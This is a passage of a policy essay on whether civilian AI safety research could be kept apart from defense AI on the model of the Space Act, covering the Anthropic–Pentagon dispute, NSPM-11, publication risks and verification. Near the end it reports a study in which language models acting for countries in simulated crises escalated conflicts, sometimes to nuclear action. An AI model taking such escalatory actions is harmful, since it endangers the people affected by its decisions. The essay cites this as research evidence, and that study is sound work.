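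The agency's knowledge of weapons was classified and Anthropic had to protect its users' privacy, so neither could hand over its data. Instead, the agency wrote a list of warning signs that it could share with the company's engineers. Anthropic used the list to generate artificial conversations for building and testing the classifier. In August 2025 the company announced that the classifier had been about 96 percent accurate in early tests and that it was already using it on real conversations. It explained publicly how the method worked and offered to share the approach with other AI companies, but the warning signs were not published.

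Military use of the models has been harder to agree on. In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "any lawful purpose", but Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk to national security", and Anthropic challenged the decision in court. Yet in April The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) cited an Axios report that the NSA was using the company's new model, Mythos Preview.

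The dispute with the Pentagon over military contracts may have affected the civilian center too. Collin Burns, the director who left in April, had just come from Anthropic. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) says he was reportedly pushed out after four days. The timing suggests the dispute played a part, though the Commerce Department's public statement only praised his successor.

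NSPM-11 then made the Pentagon's position a general policy. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable an AI system the armed forces depend on, or significantly change it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law allows, they must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the memorandum's policies. Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year, including for testing and for sharing information about threats. A company could therefore lose its military business and still help the government test its models.

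The rule about changes could also complicate safety work. If a company discovers that a model behaves dangerously, it can normally correct the model or withdraw it from civilian customers at once, but it would need the government's approval before doing so with a version that the armed forces rely on. The Pentagon's reason is sensible, since a sudden change could endanger soldiers during an operation. But the public and military versions of a model may not receive the same safety fix at the same time as a result.

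## Could open AI safety research be kept apart from defense AI in the same way?

An AI version of the Space Act would put a civilian agency in charge of safety research, require it to publish its results, and leave work mainly for military or intelligence purposes to the Defense Department. Writers on AI often mention the space program, but few discuss how the government divided it.

### What others have taken from the space program

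The closest comparison is in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), by Matt Chessen, a former American diplomat, and Craig Martell, the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer. In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China had proposed a program to develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The commission modeled the program on the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb.

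Chessen and Martell preferred the Apollo program to the Manhattan Project as a model for AI. By their estimate, each project took about 0.4 percent of the country's output a year, equivalent to $100 billion a year today. Apollo was public and civilian-led, and its technology had many uses, while the Manhattan Project was secret, military-led and aimed at a single use. They expected a secret AI project to lose the public's trust and encourage a race with China. Their program would pay for safety research, but they did not want to keep it apart from defense, and they hoped its data would support both civilian and military applications. They argued for civilian leadership and openness but said little about where civilian work should end.

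Verity Harding, a former head of policy at Google DeepMind, drew her lesson from the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in the middle of the Cold War. In *Lessons from history*, Harding (2020) praised the treaty but admitted that its drafters had not foreseen private space companies. She later used the space race as one of three examples in her book *AI Needs You*. Reviewing the book in *Silicon Sovereigns*, Chesterman (2025) called the space race a curious choice, since private interests now drive space exploration and Elon Musk is a leading figure in both space and AI.

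Other writers have used different parts of this history or left it out. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) discusses the Space Act because it let NASA sign agreements outside normal contract law, a power DARPA later received too. A RAND report on historical analogies for AI governance examines nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, but not space.

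AI research could also be organized on several rival models. A Manhattan Project for AI would concentrate development in one government program. SCSP's *Memorandum for President-Elect Trump’s Transition Team* proposes a similar arrangement, with a computing center on a military base under a general. In a CERN for AI, many governments would pay for shared equipment, as they do at the European physics laboratory. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) suggests following Intelsat, the international organization that ran communications satellites, because most uses of advanced AI will probably be commercial.

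Researchers who study AI weapons have made the proposal closest to the 1958 division. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) calls for separating civilian and military staff, models, infrastructure and funding. The four tests below come from the history of NASA and ARPA, not from any of these proposals.

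### Can officials sort the work by purpose?

Some safety research is easy to classify as civilian or military. Stopping a chatbot from encouraging a suicidal user is civilian work, and checking whether a targeting system mistakes trucks for tanks is military. But a hospital and an army both need a model that follows instructions reliably, and the same research could help them.

The Space Act divided responsibility for rockets that could carry either a warhead or a scientific probe, without banning military rockets. A civilian agency could likewise develop an AI safety method that the armed forces also used. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that civilian and military AI are the same technology in different settings, so restricting one while permitting the other is "structurally impossible". This is a strong objection to a ban on military AI, but a division like the Space Act's would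 not require a ban.

It is harder to know what else a piece of research could do. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, looked at this problem by asking what might go wrong if countries such as the United States and China did safety research together. The work might advance dangerous abilities everywhere, help one rival more than the other, expose secrets, or give a partner an opportunity for sabotage. They compared four areas:

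| Area | Example | A danger in sharing it | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Confirming how much computing power a developer used | A rival could hide a flaw in the checking tool | Lower |
| Protocols | Common rules for reporting AI accidents | A country could steer the rules to favor its own companies | Lower |
| Infrastructure | Shared computers and software for research | A partner could use them to build stronger AI | Higher |
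| Evaluation | Measuring a model's abilities | Methods for getting a model's best performance could improve a rival's models | Higher |

These are broad judgments, and Bucknall and colleagues did not rule out cooperation in the two harder areas. For example, testing whether a model produces false or biased content reveals few secrets.

A good purpose does not make research safe to share. For example, researchers treat reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, as a safety technique because it makes models better behaved. But it also makes them more useful for almost any task, including harmful ones.

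NASA had a similar problem with the GEOS-3 satellite, which had a civilian purpose but took ocean measurements that could help aim missiles. An AI law would therefore need one rule for who directs a project and another for who may see the results. The Space Act's purpose test could serve as the first, and the questions Bucknall and colleagues asked would suit the second.

More recent work is somewhat more optimistic about sharing. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), whose lead writers were Stephen Casper, Sören Mindermann and Oskar Galeev, describes "areas of mutual interest" where competitors lose little by cooperating. Like the 2025 edition, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, it cites Boeing and Airbus, which compete for sales but share aviation safety information. The 2026 list includes some risk evaluations, as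 well as verification and safety standards. But it excludes sensitive intellectual property, and AI companies could describe much of their work that way.

Lawmakers would also have to define safety research. The Technology Policy Institute's *AI Governance* (2026) finds that "AI safety" has at least four meanings in different communities. If lawmakers did not choose among them, the law would leave the president as much discretion as the Space Act did.

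### Can the government assign the people and equipment?

Eisenhower could move von Braun's team from the Army to NASA because the government employed the engineers and owned their workshops. Companies own the most capable AI models and most of the computers that run them. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes this private ownership as a departure from the history of nuclear weapons, space exploration and telecommunications.

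Chesterman gives figures for the change. Industry released all but three of the dozens of significant AI models that Stanford University tracked in 2022. In 2021 the US government allocated $1.5 billion to academic AI research outside defense, about what Google spent on DeepMind alone. About 70 percent of new PhDs in AI now go to industry, up from about 20 percent two decades ago.

The president might have some power to take control of these resources. Under the Defense Production Act, the government can require companies to accept contracts it considers necessary for national defense and can control the distribution of essential supplies. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks a literal reading might let the government direct so much computing power to its own project that nobody else could train a leading model, though she adds that whether this would work in practice is disputed. Using the Act would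 also be an awkward way to start a civilian program, because the government would have to justify it as a defense measure.

*A Manhattan Project for AI Safety*, a paper from the Foundation for American Innovation, proposes compelling company leaders to join a public-private project under the Energy Department or a civilian agency such as NIST. The project would begin by writing national safety rules. The government could give such a project authority over the companies without owning their models, but Congress would probably need to pass a law, which the companies might challenge in court.

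The government has some assets it could assign. The Hamiltonian Journal describes the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department program begun in November 2025 to use the country's 17 national laboratories, federal supercomputers and scientific data for AI. But some of these laboratories design nuclear weapons, so they are not ideal for research meant to look civilian. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes a new laboratory for the Commerce Department. An outside organization would run it under a long-term agreement, as the California Institute of Technology runs JPL for NASA.

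A civilian laboratory could also study open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. According to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, these models are about 3 to 12 months behind the strongest closed models, depending on the ability being compared. Researchers could do a lot of useful work on them without any company's permission, but they would usually learn about new dangers only after the companies did.

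Not owning the models it studies would weaken a civilian AI agency most in a dispute. NASA could refuse to encrypt data from its ocean satellites because it owned them. An AI agency that depends on voluntary access cannot insist on publishing a result, because the company can withhold its next model. Congress could make access compulsory, but regulating private companies is harder than moving a laboratory from one department to another.

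### Can researchers publish the results safely?

Researchers can often publish a way of preventing harm without helping an attacker. In the early 1960s the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, the electronic locks it used to keep people from setting off nuclear weapons without permission. Both countries were safer if neither had an unauthorized explosion. Bucknall and colleagues explain that the early locks were simple enough to describe without revealing how the weapons worked.

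A similar method for AI is filtering training data, which means removing dangerous material before a model learns from it. The 2026 Singapore Consensus describes this as the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove from an open-weight model. If researchers publish a better filter, every developer can use it, but someone who wants to misuse a filtered model still has to find the missing material and train the model on it.

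A test that reveals a weakness is different because the weakness may still be there when people read about it. If the model runs only on a company's own computers, researchers can tell the company first and publish after it fixes the problem. That does not work well for an open-weight model, because the developer cannot recall copies people have already downloaded.

Tests can also reveal ways to make a model stronger, because evaluators try to get the best performance they can to avoid underestimating the danger. Bucknall and colleagues give the harmless example of telling a model to "think step by step", which greatly improved results on many tasks. A test can also show someone trying to build a dangerous model whether they are making progress.

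The exception for secrets would affect a civilian AI agency more than it affected NASA. Most of what NASA learned about the Moon and planets had no military use, but a center that tests models for dangerous abilities produces the kind of information that officials want to withhold. The center could still publish overall results, perhaps using the secure testing systems that Bucknall and colleagues mention, which keep the test data private.

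Some proposals would make secrecy the default for sensitive research. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) discusses using the Atomic Energy Act as a model for letting agencies classify AI research, even research done outside the government. A former Pentagon official, speaking in *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, warned that Chinese researchers had already adapted American open-source AI for military use. But the official was talking about usable AI systems, which are much riskier to publish than most safety methods.

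Secrecy might also fail to keep rivals behind. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports the philosopher Toby Ord's point that important ideas leaked even from Los Alamos, the secret laboratory where scientists designed the atomic bomb. Ord expects ideas about AI to leak too, so a country that puts off safety research until it is close to building very powerful AI would have little time before its rivals caught up. He is mainly arguing for starting early, but if he is right, a country may also give up less than it thinks by sharing safety methods.

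### Would rivals believe the civilian label?

NASA's civilian status reassured other countries only as long as they believed it, and the U-2 cover story gave them reason to doubt it. Foreign governments would have similar reasons to doubt an American AI agency, especially if it used models from companies that also worked for the Pentagon.

Even so, Chinese and Western experts are willing to work together on safety. Singapore organized meetings on research priorities in April 2025 and May 2026. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the 2026 Singapore Consensus. They included staff of the British, Japanese and South Korean AI institutes, the European AI Office, and a research academy under China's industry ministry. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and Huawei also contributed. No contributor listed the American civilian center as an affiliation.

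The British institute has open ties to defense and intelligence agencies, so the Chinese participants evidently did not insist on purely civilian partners. But a government risks little by letting its experts help write a list of research topics, and it would risk more by letting a rival examine its models.

Governments have done some joint testing through an international network of AI institutes, which began in November 2024. Bucknall and colleagues report that its members used software from Britain and Singapore in a trial exercise. In 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to a source cited in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). China was not a founding member, so the network is better evidence of trust between friendly governments than between rivals.

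University researchers have cooperated more freely. China has been the most common foreign partner on American AI safety papers since 2017, when it overtook Britain. This cooperation developed without a civilian agency, and stricter rules on research with China could reduce it even if one were created.

Inspectors cannot yet check promises about AI as they can check some promises about weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives the example of a 1987 nuclear missile treaty, which banned one Soviet missile but not another that looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons coming from their warheads. No such instrument can prove that an AI model is harmless. Researchers are studying what happens inside models, but experts do not yet agree on how to interpret the results.

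Governments may be able to verify narrower claims, such as how much computing power a developer used. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the verification tools in public and paying people who find mistakes, to make it harder for a rival to hide a flaw in them.

Rivals could use an American agency's published research without believing that the agency was purely civilian. A Chinese laboratory can repeat a published experiment without trusting the agency that paid for it, just as foreign scientists could examine NASA's Moon rocks for themselves. The laboratory would learn whether the result was correct, but not whether the agency was also doing secret work.

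### Would separation make defense AI more dangerous?

The main argument against separation is that the armed forces will use AI anyway and need the best safety research. If the leading researchers stay away, people with less experience may have to make weapons and command systems safe, where a mistake could be much worse than in most civilian uses.

Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an Energy Department national laboratory, think current safety methods are not good enough for advanced models in military use. They want AI researchers to take a leading part in arms control research, because diplomats and weapons inspectors do not fully understand the new risks. As evidence they cite a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues, who had five language models make decisions for countries in simulated crises. All five tended to escalate the conflicts, sometimes suddenly, and most of them chose violent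 or nuclear action in rare cases. A later study of 12 newer models found similar problems and concluded that better reasoning did not solve them.

These experiments support studying military risks, but they do not show that the researchers must work for the military. Rivera and colleagues used commercially available models and published their results. Civilian scientists can study how AI might behave in a war, just as they can study the effects of nuclear weapons, without helping to run a real command system.

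They cannot learn everything that way, because a model may work well in a laboratory and fail with the sensors, maps and orders that soldiers use. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the example of a targeting system trained in forests that misidentifies vehicles in a desert. Finding such a fault may require access to secret equipment and data. Simmons-Edler and colleagues also report that armed forces in many countries worry about lacking AI expertise, and want researchers to help write the rules for AI weapons.

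The same group also wants civilian and military work kept separate, because it fears that secret funding will limit what universities can publish and whom they can work with. The two aims are compatible, because researchers can advise the armed forces on testing without moving their laboratories into a defense program or accepting military control over their other work.

Germany is moving away from strict separation of civilian and military research. Some of its universities have "civil clauses" that commit them to research for peaceful purposes. According to *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses at universities* (2025), an expert commission recommended reconsidering the strict separation so that each side could benefit from the other's discoveries. The governing parties have since promised to remove obstacles to joint work.

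Under an AI law modeled on the Space Act, the armed forces could still use civilian discoveries. They could read published safety research, and the law could require the civilian agency to help them apply it. Getting information out of the military would be harder. If a secret system failed in a way that could also affect hospitals or banks, civilian researchers might never hear about it. NASA lost money on Vega because the Air Force did not tell it about Agena B, even though the law required the two to keep each other informed. An AI law would need a stronger duty to report such failures, and civilian staff with security clearances who could warn others about the general problem without revealing the weapon.
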